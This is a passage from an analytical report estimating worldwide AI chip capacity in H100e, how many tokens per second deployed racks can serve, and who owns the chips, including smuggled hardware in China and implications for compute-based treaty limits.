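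An inference share of two thirds is still possible. It matches the upper figure for OpenAI's models when Microsoft's chips are included, and many companies that only run other developers' models must have shares well above that. But it is a guess at the global share, and the Anthropic accounts suggest that at least one of the largest developers is far below it.

### A range in H100e

Reasonable low, middle and high shares for inference are 30%, 50% and 70%. The low share is near the bottom of Anthropic's range for early 2026, the middle share is OpenAI's for 2025, and the high share is Facebook's from 2022, which is slightly above the two-thirds claim. The table applies these shares to the total capacity running at the end of 2025 under each deployment lag. The last column is based on the larger total growing 2.6-fold in 2026, to about 42 million H100e, while the shares stay the same.

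| Share used for inference | End of 2025, two-quarter lag (12 million H100e running) | End of 2025, one-quarter lag (16 million) | End of 2026, projected (42 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6 million | 4.8 million | 12 million |
| 50% | 6 million | 8 million | 21 million |
| 70% | 8.4 million | 11.2 million | 29 million |

Estimates for the end of 2025 range from 3.6 to 11.2 million H100e, a factor of about three. The inference share accounts for more of this range than the deployment lag, which changes each result by only a third.

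The true share may be somewhat above 50%. With a one-quarter lag, about 10 million of the 16 million H100e were outside the five largest US developers. Epoch AI suggests that smaller language model companies, firms running openly released models, and recommender systems used much of that capacity. Few of these users train models as large as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so they probably use a larger share of their capacity for inference. If the five developers used 45% of their chips for inference and everyone else used 60%, the world share would be 54%. But the 60% applies to most of the chips, and nobody has measured it.

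Including text that models generate for training would raise the result further. In the middle case, 8 million H100e are not serving users. If a quarter of that capacity is generating attempts for reinforcement learning, writing training data or assisting researchers, the total running inference in the technical sense rises from 8 million H100e to 10 million. A treaty that capped inference would have to state whether this work counts. If it didn't count, an operator could describe customer service as data generation, and an inspector who saw only the chips' activity would struggle to disprove it.

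A regime concerned with what the chips could do would use the total running capacity, 12 to 16 million H100e at the end of 2025, regardless of how much of it ran inference. It would also plan for the 4 to 8 million H100e that vendors had sold but that were not yet running.

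## From chips to tokens per second

About 12 to 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, but that figure doesn't show how much text the chips could produce, because H100e doesn't account for memory speed. In May 2026, Epoch AI published a model that converts a count of Nvidia racks into output tokens per second. For the same racks and language model, its estimates range from 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second, depending on how much text comes with each request.

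### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel. For every token, each layer of the model computes numbers, called keys and values, that the model uses when processing later tokens. The chips keep these in memory as the KV cache so that they don't have to process the input again for every new token. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and each step requires reading the weights and the request's KV cache from memory.

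Arithmetic limits prefill, because the chips read the weights once for thousands of input tokens. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, usually limits decode. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations and read 576 terabytes per second, or 1,250 operations per byte. Decoding for one user takes about two operations per weight, and a 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the rack would perform only about four operations per byte read, or about 0.3% of its peak arithmetic.

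Operators get around this by serving many users in one batch, so that a single reading of the weights produces a token for each of them, but each user then receives tokens more slowly. Nexithon Technologies reports November 2026 benchmark results for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system. With five requests in progress, the system generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, the same type of system generated 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got 32, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. A figure for tokens per second therefore means little without the number of users and the speed each one gets.

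### Kimi K2.6 on 72-GPU racks

Epoch AI modeled Kimi K2.6 running on every GB200 and GB300 that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, and assumed all of these chips were in racks of 72. Kimi K2.6 is an open model with 1 trillion weights that uses 32 billion of them for each token.

| | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs sold | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Racks | 27,000 | 21,000 |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second, per rack | 720 quadrillion | 1,080 quadrillion |
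| Memory per rack | 13.4 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth per rack | 576 TB/s | 576 TB/s |

Take a GB200 rack serving a batch of B users, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Four quantities determine how long the batch takes:

1. **Reading the weights.** At 4 bits each, 1 trillion weights take up 500 GB. Reading them takes 500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s = 0.87 ms. The rack does this for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes about 868 ms however many users there are.
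2. **Reading the KV cache.** Each user's cache is about 280 MB. Reading it 1,000 times takes about 0.5 ms per user.
3. **Prefill arithmetic.** Two operations for each of 32 billion weights, over 8,000 tokens, take 0.7 ms at peak speed. Attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, brings this to about 1 ms per user.
4. **Decode arithmetic.** Epoch AI uses 0.5 ms per user for the 1,000 output tokens.

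Prefill leaves memory bandwidth idle and decode leaves arithmetic idle, so serving software overlaps them, working on the next batch's input while it writes the current batch's output. This technique is called chunked prefill. With perfect overlap, a batch takes as long as the larger of the two totals:

arithmetic = 1.5 × B ms

memory = 869 + 0.5 × B ms

Reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal time at a batch of about 870 users. Below that size, adding users raises throughput because each read of the weights serves the whole batch. Above it, arithmetic is the limit, so adding users slows everyone down without raising throughput.

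| Users in the batch | Time for the batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3 s | 667,000 | 333 |

Epoch AI's article derives 0.3 ms per user for decode arithmetic but uses 0.5 ms in its calculation. Recalculating from the model's dimensions (61 layers with 64 attention heads each) gives 0.28 ms, so the 0.5 looks like a mistake. With 0.3 ms, throughput stops rising at about 1,090 users instead of 870, and the maximum is 15% higher, at 769,000 tokens per second. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

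Epoch AI also allows for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. This can triple decode speed at a given batch size, but it doesn't speed up prefill, so overall throughput rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2. There is no gain once arithmetic limits throughput. With both techniques, the theoretical model gives about 610,000 tokens per second per GB200 rack and 36 billion across all the racks.

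### Fitting the model to benchmarks

Real systems are slower than this because chips have to exchange data with each other and software adds delays. Epoch AI corrected for these losses using InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as a reproducible, vendor-neutral benchmark of AI chips and the software that runs on them. Epoch AI took 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6, and adjusted three parameters until its own model's predictions matched the measured times as closely as possible. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 ms per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend communicating.

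These corrections reduce a GB200 rack's throughput to about 400,000 tokens per second. This is close to the 433,000 (65% of the table's 667,000 maximum) expected if arithmetic is still the main limit.

Epoch AI's published total of 20 billion tokens per second is also consistent with a simple check. At 400,000 tokens per second each, 27,000 GB200 racks produce 10.8 billion. A GB300 rack has the same memory bandwidth and 50% more 4-bit arithmetic, so it should produce between 400,000 and 600,000. The 21,000 GB300 racks therefore add 8.4 to 12.6 billion, for a total of 19 to 23 billion.

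The calibration uses 111 runs, but its figure for a full rack is an extrapolation, because the largest Kimi runs on InferenceX used far fewer than 72 GPUs. Before the adjustment, the theoretical model overestimated measured throughput by a factor of five on average, though the error was smaller at high throughput, where the world estimate applies.

Epoch AI repeated the calculation for longer inputs. The third column below adds the input tokens that the racks would process in the same second.

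| Tokens in and out per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 500 million | 65 billion |

### Why longer inputs matter so much

Output falls fortyfold from the first row to the last, even though the chips and the model are the same. Much of the fall occurs because the racks process 16 times as much input for each output token. The spread is less than threefold when input and output are counted together.

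The rest comes from attention, which relates each input token to all the tokens before it, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the input's length. For Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, going from 8,000 to 128,000 input tokens raises the time per request from 0.7 to 11 ms for the arithmetic involving weights, and from about 0.2 to 46 ms for attention.

Agents typically send long inputs because they carry a growing record of files, instructions and earlier steps from one request to the next. Nvidia cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, showing that the average input per request grew about fourfold. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents now dominate the traffic of companies serving models. Its benchmark replays real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. In the benchmark's runs of the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median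 request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens.

But Epoch AI's long-input figure is probably too low for agents, because it is calculated as if every request were new. In an agent's session, the model has already processed almost all of the input, and in the AgentX traces the system can reuse more than 95% of the input from the KV cache. If a rack reuses 95% of a 128,000-token input, it processes only 6,400 new tokens, which by the same formulas takes about 5 ms of arithmetic instead of 57 ms.

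To save that work, the rack has to keep the cache between requests, so memory capacity becomes a limit as well as memory speed. The cache for a 128,000-token session takes up about 4.5 GB, so a GB200 rack has room for roughly 2,900 such sessions after loading the weights. Quilici and colleagues report that, when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a B200 system could hold about 22 million tokens of context and a B300 system 43 million. The B300 has only 50% more memory, but the weights take up the same space on both systems, so the B300 had nearly twice as much left for context.

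Storage outside the GPUs can help too. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius in which eight B300s served 512 coding sessions at once. With only the GPUs' own memory, the system spent 60% of its prefill work recomputing text it had seen before. Adding a shared store of flash memory raised output per GPU-hour by a factor of 3.7. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so the test may have favored it, but the AgentX results also show that losing cached work substantially reduces output.

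### From a theoretical maximum to usable capacity

Epoch AI's figure of 20 billion tokens per second is what 3.4 million GPUs would produce if they all ran the same model at full load. Those GPUs made up about 40% of the computing power that vendors had sold by then. The whole stock would probably produce less than the 50 billion tokens per second that dividing by 0.4 gives, because much of the remainder is Hopper chips, which produce fewer tokens per H100e than Blackwells do.

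The figure also includes chips that were not yet running or were training models. If 80% of the racks were running and half of those served users, the total for short requests would fall from 20 billion to 8 billion, and the total for long ones from 500 million to 200 million. The 80% may be too high for the end of 2025, because these were Nvidia's newest products.

Throughput also depends on the model. Epoch AI thinks Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which costs 7.5 times as much per output token. Quilici and colleagues put Anthropic's largest models in the same size range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The same racks would produce fewer tokens per second with models of that size, and many more with the small models that handle simple requests.

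### Comparing capacity with demand

Google said in the spring of 2026 that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products. The research group Exponential View estimated the total for all providers worldwide at 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Epoch AI, which cites both figures, notes that Google's figure very likely includes input as well as output tokens. If there were eight input tokens for every output token, Google would be generating only about 130 million output tokens per second.

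The world estimate of 5 billion tokens per second covers tokens "processed", so it probably includes input as well as output. Epoch AI compares it with the Blackwell racks' capacity for output alone, and concludes that the racks could meet all of this demand if requests were short or medium in length. If input capacity is counted too, the demand is only about 3% of the racks' total capacity for short and medium requests, and 8% for long ones. Excluding chips that are training models or not yet running raises these shares to about 7% to 19%.

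Epoch AI's other measure of demand starts from heavy users:

- Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. With 25 input tokens for every output token, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day.
- Apple reportedly allowed some engineers to spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At Kimi K2.6's prices, this would buy about 25 million output tokens.

About 14 million software engineers use AI daily. If all of them used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Both estimates assume inputs of 25,000 tokens, for which the racks can produce 6 billion output tokens per second. Epoch AI warns that the racks would struggle to meet the high estimate with inputs of 128,000 tokens, which reduce their capacity to 500 million. But if Meta's 60 trillion tokens had come from requests with inputs that long, only about a fifth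 as many of them would have been output tokens, and the low estimate would drop to about 30 million per second.

So these figures don't show that the world was short of capacity in early 2026, but they don't rule out a shortage for the largest models. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours, which suggests it was short of chips at those times. Demand varies over the day, and one company's spare chips can't serve another company's customers unless someone rents them out.

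Growth is the better argument for a coming shortage. Both Google's token count and the world estimate were growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expected capacity for a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. At those rates, and starting from the 7% to 19% above, demand would catch up with the capacity for serving Kimi K2.6 in roughly 1.5 to 2.5 years. This is only a rough guide, since some of the growth in tokens comes from small models and from agents rereading text already in the cache. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), an article on Nvidia's blog, cites OpenRouter data showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. A shift from chat to agents can therefore raise token counts much faster than it raises the need for chips.

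### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which is meant to replace peak arithmetic speed as the measure for comparing inference hardware. The index also accounts for memory and communication between chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip could handle and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents. It puts a GB300 at about 25 H100s for agentic work, compared with 2.5 by 8-bit arithmetic speed.

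The Index gives different scores to the same chip depending on how the operator connects it. According to Nexithon Technologies, the same GPU silicon has about 1.9 times as much modeled capacity in a GB300 rack, where 72 GPUs share fast links, as in a B300 server, where only eight do. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a larger measured gap from SemiAnalysis, in which a B200 serving the model DeepSeek R1 produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack. But in the AgentX tests, eight-GPU servers delivered more throughput per dollar than the racks for one smaller model, MiniMax M3.

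A separate benchmark offers some support for the factor of 25 over 2.5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports that the GB300 scored about 20 times as high as Hopper. The benchmark's main measure is agents per megawatt. If the 20 is also per megawatt, the ratio per chip would be closer to 30, because a GB300 needs about one and a half times as much power as a Hopper chip.

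Li combined the Index with Epoch AI's chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the average H100e in the stock could do about 77% more agentic work than a year earlier. Since both growth rates come from the same sales, the difference reflects a change in the mix of chips, with Blackwell racks making up more of the total and Hoppers less.

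The new rate is also well above the 3.4-fold growth that Epoch AI projected in May. Epoch based that projection on growth in arithmetic (3.4-fold a year) and memory bandwidth (4.1-fold a year), and assumed that the slower of the two would determine the long-run growth rate. The Index also counts communication between chips, which may explain why it shows faster growth than either. The result also depends on the choice of workload, and a measure based on short chat requests might have grown less.

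### What this means for limits written in H100e

A treaty that limited an operator to 1 million H100e would allow it to hold 1 million H100s or 400,000 GB300s. By the Index, the GB300s could do as much agentic work as 10 million H100s, so one operator could have ten times the capacity of another at the same legal limit. An operator at the limit could also expand its capacity every year by replacing old chips with newer ones. Even within the Hopper generation, an H200 counts as one H100e because it has the same peak arithmetic as an H100, although it has more memory and about 40% more bandwidth.

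Buyers would have an incentive to choose chips with as much memory bandwidth as possible per unit of arithmetic. Some designs already go far in this direction. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Groq's chips, which use memory built into the processor and can move data at 150 TB/s, about 19 times the rate of one GPU in a GB200 rack. Each Groq chip holds very little data, so an operator needs many of them to run a large model.

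Limiting memory bandwidth instead would create other problems. Epoch AI already estimates the total bandwidth of the high-bandwidth memory shipped with AI chips, by multiplying the number of each type sold by its bandwidth. This method would count Groq's chips as zero because they have no high-bandwidth memory. Bandwidth is also a poor measure of prefill capacity. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that agents' need for arithmetic relative to bandwidth and memory varies widely with the task and the model, and points to more specialized chips such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX. An operator could use one type of chip for prefill and another for decode, and no single specification would measure the capacity of both.

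A limit on tokens per second would be closer to what regulators care about, but nobody can calculate tokens per second from a list of chips alone, because it also depends on the model, the length of the requests and the software. Wing reports that AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second on Qwen3.5 between February and May 2026, after three changes to an open-source program. The software probably hardly worked on that chip at first, so a nineteenfold gain would be unusual on a well-tuned system, but a declared token capacity could still be out of date within months.

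New hardware will make it harder to convert chip counts into tokens per second. Koparkar reports that Vera Rubin racks handle up to 30 times as much agentic work per megawatt as GB300 racks. This is Nvidia's own best-case measurement, but even a third of that gain would be large for one generation, and a limit on power would not account for it either.

An index like Epoch AI's could convert each type of chip into a common unit for a stated workload, if the treaty allowed regular updates. It would need the number of chips of each model, the memory attached to them and how many share fast links. If a register recorded only the total in H100e, inspectors would lack this information and could not recalculate old declarations when the conversion changed.

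## Who owns and hosts the data center chips

No register records who holds each chip, so the main public source on ownership is Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners model, which starts from vendors' sales and divides the total among companies. Chips that a company designs for itself are easy to assign. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs through 2025 to Google, all Trainiums to Amazon, and all Huawei chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has many large customers and doesn't publish what each one buys.

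### Dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers

Nvidia often tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, but it hasn't always described the same group. Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to mean those four plus Meta.

| Quarter ending | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue | Companies, as Epoch AI reads the statement |
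|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | roughly 45% | the four cloud companies |
| January 2025 | about 50% | the four cloud companies |
| April 2025 | just under 50% | the four cloud companies |
| July 2025 | about 50% | the four cloud companies |
| January 2026 | slightly over 50% | the four plus Meta |

Much of Nvidia's hardware goes first to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Epoch AI assumes the revenue shares refer to the final customer, since cloud companies could hardly account for half of revenue through direct purchases alone.

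Epoch AI uses two sets of analysts' estimates to split the total among the companies. Bloomberg estimated each company's share of all Nvidia's revenue, including gaming. Data centers brought in about 88% of that revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's 19% share, divided by 0.88, is between 21% and 22% of data center revenue. The research firm Omdia estimated the number of chips each company bought.

| Company | Bloomberg: share of all revenue, to January 2025 | Omdia: Nvidia AI chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: same, 2025 |
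|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | | 125,000 | 5% | 7% to 8% |

Omdia and Epoch AI both estimate that Microsoft bought about twice as much as the next-largest customer. Omdia's figures add up to 1.2 million chips, or 45% of the 2.67 million Hoppers in Epoch AI's count for 2024. Epoch AI's revenue shares for that year add up to 53%. Omdia published its estimate late in 2024 and may not have covered the full year, which would explain the difference.

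Capital spending provides a rough check on estimates of Microsoft's and Meta's shares of Nvidia's revenue, because both companies rely mainly on Nvidia chips. (Google and Amazon also spend heavily on their own chips, and Amazon on warehouses.) If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, even though AI was probably driving that spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%, which implies that Meta spent roughly $26 billion on Nvidia hardware, a little over a third of its $72 billion of capital spending. But a second calculation, which works from capital spending directly, gives shares of 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, so estimates based on this evidence are uncertain by at least two or three percentage points.

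Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, roughly half as much as Meta. Oracle leases its data centers, so nearly all of that money went on equipment, and Epoch AI estimates its share at somewhat more than half of Meta's.

Finally, the shares have to agree with Nvidia's statements. The four cloud companies' shares for 2025 add up to about 47%, slightly below the 50% that Nvidia gave for most of the year, so at least one may be a little low. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Epoch AI reduced all five shares so that they added up to 53%.

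### The correction for bulk discounts

A company that pays less per chip gets more chips than its share of revenue suggests. According to SemiAnalysis, hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less than neoclouds for Hopper and Blackwell servers. Let P be the full price, d the discount, and h the hyperscalers' share of all chips sold. The average price is then:

average price = h × P(1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P(1 − hd)

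Dividing this by the price hyperscalers pay, P(1 − d), shows how many chips they get per dollar compared with the average customer:

factor = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With h = 0.5, the two ends of the range are:

- d = 0.05: 0.975 ÷ 0.95 = 1.026
- d = 0.10: 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.056

Epoch AI rounds these to 1.03 and 1.06, so half of Nvidia's revenue corresponds to between 51% and 53% of its chips. The variable h is a share of chips and Nvidia reports a share of revenue, but starting from half of revenue gives almost the same values, 1.026 and 1.053. The correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the shares. For example, raising Meta's share from 11% to 13% increased its estimated purchases by 18%.

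### Holdings at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The table combines that share with estimates for individual owners and a world total of 20 million H100e. The combined row for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle and the row for all other owners were calculated by subtraction.

| Owner | H100e | Share of world total |
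|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% |
| – Google | 5 million | 25% |
| – Meta | 2.3 million | 12% |
| – Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 6.9 million | 35% |
| Chinese companies, through official channels | 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.55 million | 3% |
| All others, including smuggled chips in China | 3.3 million | 17% |

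Google's lead comes from its own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million), compared with only about 1 million H100e of Nvidia hardware. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums also explain why the hyperscalers hold 71% of all computing power but only about 60% of the computing power of Nvidia chips. The figures exclude the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI says are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's.

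The April 2026 announcement of the model first put the hyperscalers' share of the world total at "over 60%" and now puts it at "over 70%". The figure changed because the model had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the remainder for other owners and so had counted about 1 million H100e twice, as Epoch AI (2026) explains in its list of changes. The hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100e would be 68% of the world total with that extra million included, and are 71% without it.

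Epoch AI's articles don't give Oracle's holdings, but the size of the error allows a rough estimate. If the remainder included all of Oracle's Nvidia chips, Oracle owned about 1 million H100e. That is plausible, because Epoch AI thinks Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025 alone. About half of those went to the Abilene site.

The rows measure slightly different things. The hyperscalers' figures come from sales and include chips that were not yet running, and CoreWeave's includes chips that were probably waiting for power. But Epoch AI bases xAI's figure mostly on the capacity operating at xAI's two Colossus sites, so any other chips that xAI had bought but not switched on are in the last row.

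The hyperscalers' combined share is more certain than the split among them. Nvidia's statements limit the total, so if Epoch AI has overestimated Microsoft's share, it has probably underestimated the others'. Nvidia supplied somewhat over 60% of the world's computing power, so an error of five percentage points in the hyperscalers' share of its chips would change their combined 71% share by about three points.

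### Newer evidence from 2026

Epoch AI's published shares stop at December 2025, but Nvidia has since begun to report dollar figures for two groups of data center customers. Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter ended October 25, 2026. Of this, $60.1 billion came from "Hyperscale" customers and $47.5 billion from "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise", according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, puts the second group's share at 44.1%, down from 45.3% a quarter earlier.

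The other 56% probably includes revenue from more companies than the same five hyperscalers. Hyperscale revenue grew 71% in a year, so it was about $35 billion in the quarter ending October 2025, or 69% of Nvidia's data center revenue. In the next quarter, data center revenue rose 22% to about $62.5 billion. Nvidia said then that its five largest cloud customers accounted for slightly over half of that, or about $33 billion, and that hyperscaler revenue had increased. If the new category covered only those five, their revenue would have fallen from $35 billion to $33 billion. If it covers more companies, the five accounted for less than 56% of revenue in the latest quarter, and the 69% is not evidence that Epoch AI's shares for 2025 were too low.

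Some AI developers are also starting to own chips. Broadcom says Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of hardware based on Google's TPUv7, and Broadcom's chief executive spoke of 1 GW for Anthropic in 2026. At about 1,700 watts of IT power per chip, 1 GW would run roughly 600,000 TPUs, or 1.4 million H100e, which is more than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. If the hardware arrives on schedule, Anthropic will own between 10% and 20% of the TPUs made in 2026, and assigning every TPU to Google will no longer be accurate.

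### Chips in China

Official purchases by Chinese companies include Huawei's chips, chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export controls, and A100s bought before the controls began in 2022. Epoch AI uses "Chinese" to describe the buyers, not to indicate government ownership. It does not track where the chips are, though most are probably in China.

The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, but this includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

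| H100e | Epoch AI | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Official imports | 420,000 | 460,000 |
| Chips by Chinese designers | 700,000 (Huawei only) | 904,000 |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 452,000 |
| Total owned in China | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
| Rented abroad | not counted | 1 million |

The totals match partly by coincidence, because ChinaTalk's higher count of domestic chips offsets its lower estimate of smuggling. About 200,000 H100e of its domestic count comes from companies other than Huawei, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with 70,500. The two counts also share data, since ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's figures for official imports and for Huawei. A more independent estimate, in a companion article on ChinaTalk, is also about 2.8 million H100e. It is based on the computing that Chinese developers need to train and serve their models.

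According to a reader's comment on the first article, a Chinese official said in a speech that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100e if the figure is for 16-bit operations, but only about 800,000 if it is for 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent between 600,000 and 1.8 million H100e of chips abroad. The largest uncertainty is the size of a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Because ByteDance rents those chips, a table of owners would list them under Oracle rather than ByteDance.

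H100e is also a poor measure of China's inference capacity. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because export controls limited their arithmetic speed. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than an H100 for serving models. If each H20 counted as one H100 for inference, the H20s alone would exceed all of China's official holdings in the table. Counting chips by inference performance would also raise the totals for other owners' Blackwells, so China's share of the world total would rise by less than this suggests.

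China's official holdings may also have grown in 2026. The think tank IFP reports that a US rule issued in January allows H200 exports to China case by case, and that Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so delivering them all would nearly triple the official total. However, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data center chips in China in its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027, so large deliveries do not seem imminent.

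### How many smuggled chips China holds

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate blends two calculations:

1. **Reported cases.** Allegations in indictments and press investigations add up to almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI allows for false or overstated reports and assumes that the cases that came to light represent between 10% and 80% of the total. The result is about 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.
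2. **Resale in China.** Multiplying the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, and allowing for chips that bypass them, gives about 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Most of the uncertainty in the first calculation is about how many cases remain undiscovered. The second calculation multiplies two guesses, so its range is wide.

Earlier estimates are lower but well within the interval. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024, and the underlying study by Grunewald and Fist has a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips, or 159,000 H100e, for 2024. Its estimate for 2025 is three times its 2024 figure, at 480,000 H100e, compared with ChinaTalk's 312,000 for 2025. Part of the difference is due to Epoch AI assuming a larger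 proportion of Blackwells. These estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both built on the CNAS model.

Smuggling changes who holds the chips but not the world total, because the sales count already includes them from when Nvidia recorded revenue from their first buyer. Epoch AI assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from the purchases of hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so all of them come out of the 3.3 million H100e in the table's last row. Moving 660,000 to China leaves 2.6 million for all other owners, with a range of 1.7 to 3 million based on the interval for smuggling. China's share of the world total rises from just over 5% to about 9%, with a range of 7% to 14%.

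### Other neoclouds and "sovereign AI"

Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the remaining Nvidia chips, but it has no full breakdown. There are at least dozens of neoclouds, including Nebius, Lambda and Nscale. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is true, those 15 own less than 0.85 million H100e, and at least 1.7 million belong to smaller neoclouds, clouds in other regions, enterprises and research institutions. But CoreWeave had an interest in citing a flattering comparison, so the 15 may own more.

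"Sovereign AI" is Nvidia's marketing term for computing projects that governments outside the United States support in order to build up their own AI industries. It accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Nvidia supplied roughly 60% of the 13.3 million H100e that vendors added that year, so if these customers bought an average mix of chips:

13.3 million × 0.60 × 0.15 ≈ 1.2 million H100e

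Companies rather than governments own most "sovereign AI" projects, and many of these companies are neoclouds. Giving sovereign AI its own row in a table of owners would therefore double-count the chips that neoclouds own. Nvidia has named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main sources of its sovereign AI revenue. Epoch AI infers from that list that few of the chips are in US hyperscalers' foreign data centers.

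Public lists of clusters show only a small part of this capacity. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks Nvidia clusters by owner or operator and separates those in operation from those still being installed or only announced. As of July 1, 2026, it listed about 461,000 deployed Hoppers and 120,000 deployed Blackwells. These equal about 12% of the Hoppers and 4% of the Blackwells that Nvidia had sold outside China by late 2025.

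Most of the largest sovereign projects in the index don't exist yet. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN has announced up to 600,000 GB300s, and South Korea has a national program for 260,000 Blackwells. Those already deployed are far smaller, such as 13,800 GPUs at a site of the French developer Mistral and 10,000 at Deutsche Telekom's site in Munich. 1.2 million H100e would be about 480,000 Blackwells, at 2.5 H100e each, so the chips behind Nvidia's sovereign revenue must be mostly in clusters that the index doesn't list or classifies as unfinished. The index's classifications are conservative. In July 2026 it still listed the 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 as being installed, though Epoch AI had counted them as operational the year before.

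Lists like this also overstate the share of computing power held by public institutions, because governments publish the exact size of their supercomputers while companies often disclose nothing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that companies held 80% of the computing power in its dataset in 2025, but their true share was probably higher.

### Chips in leased buildings

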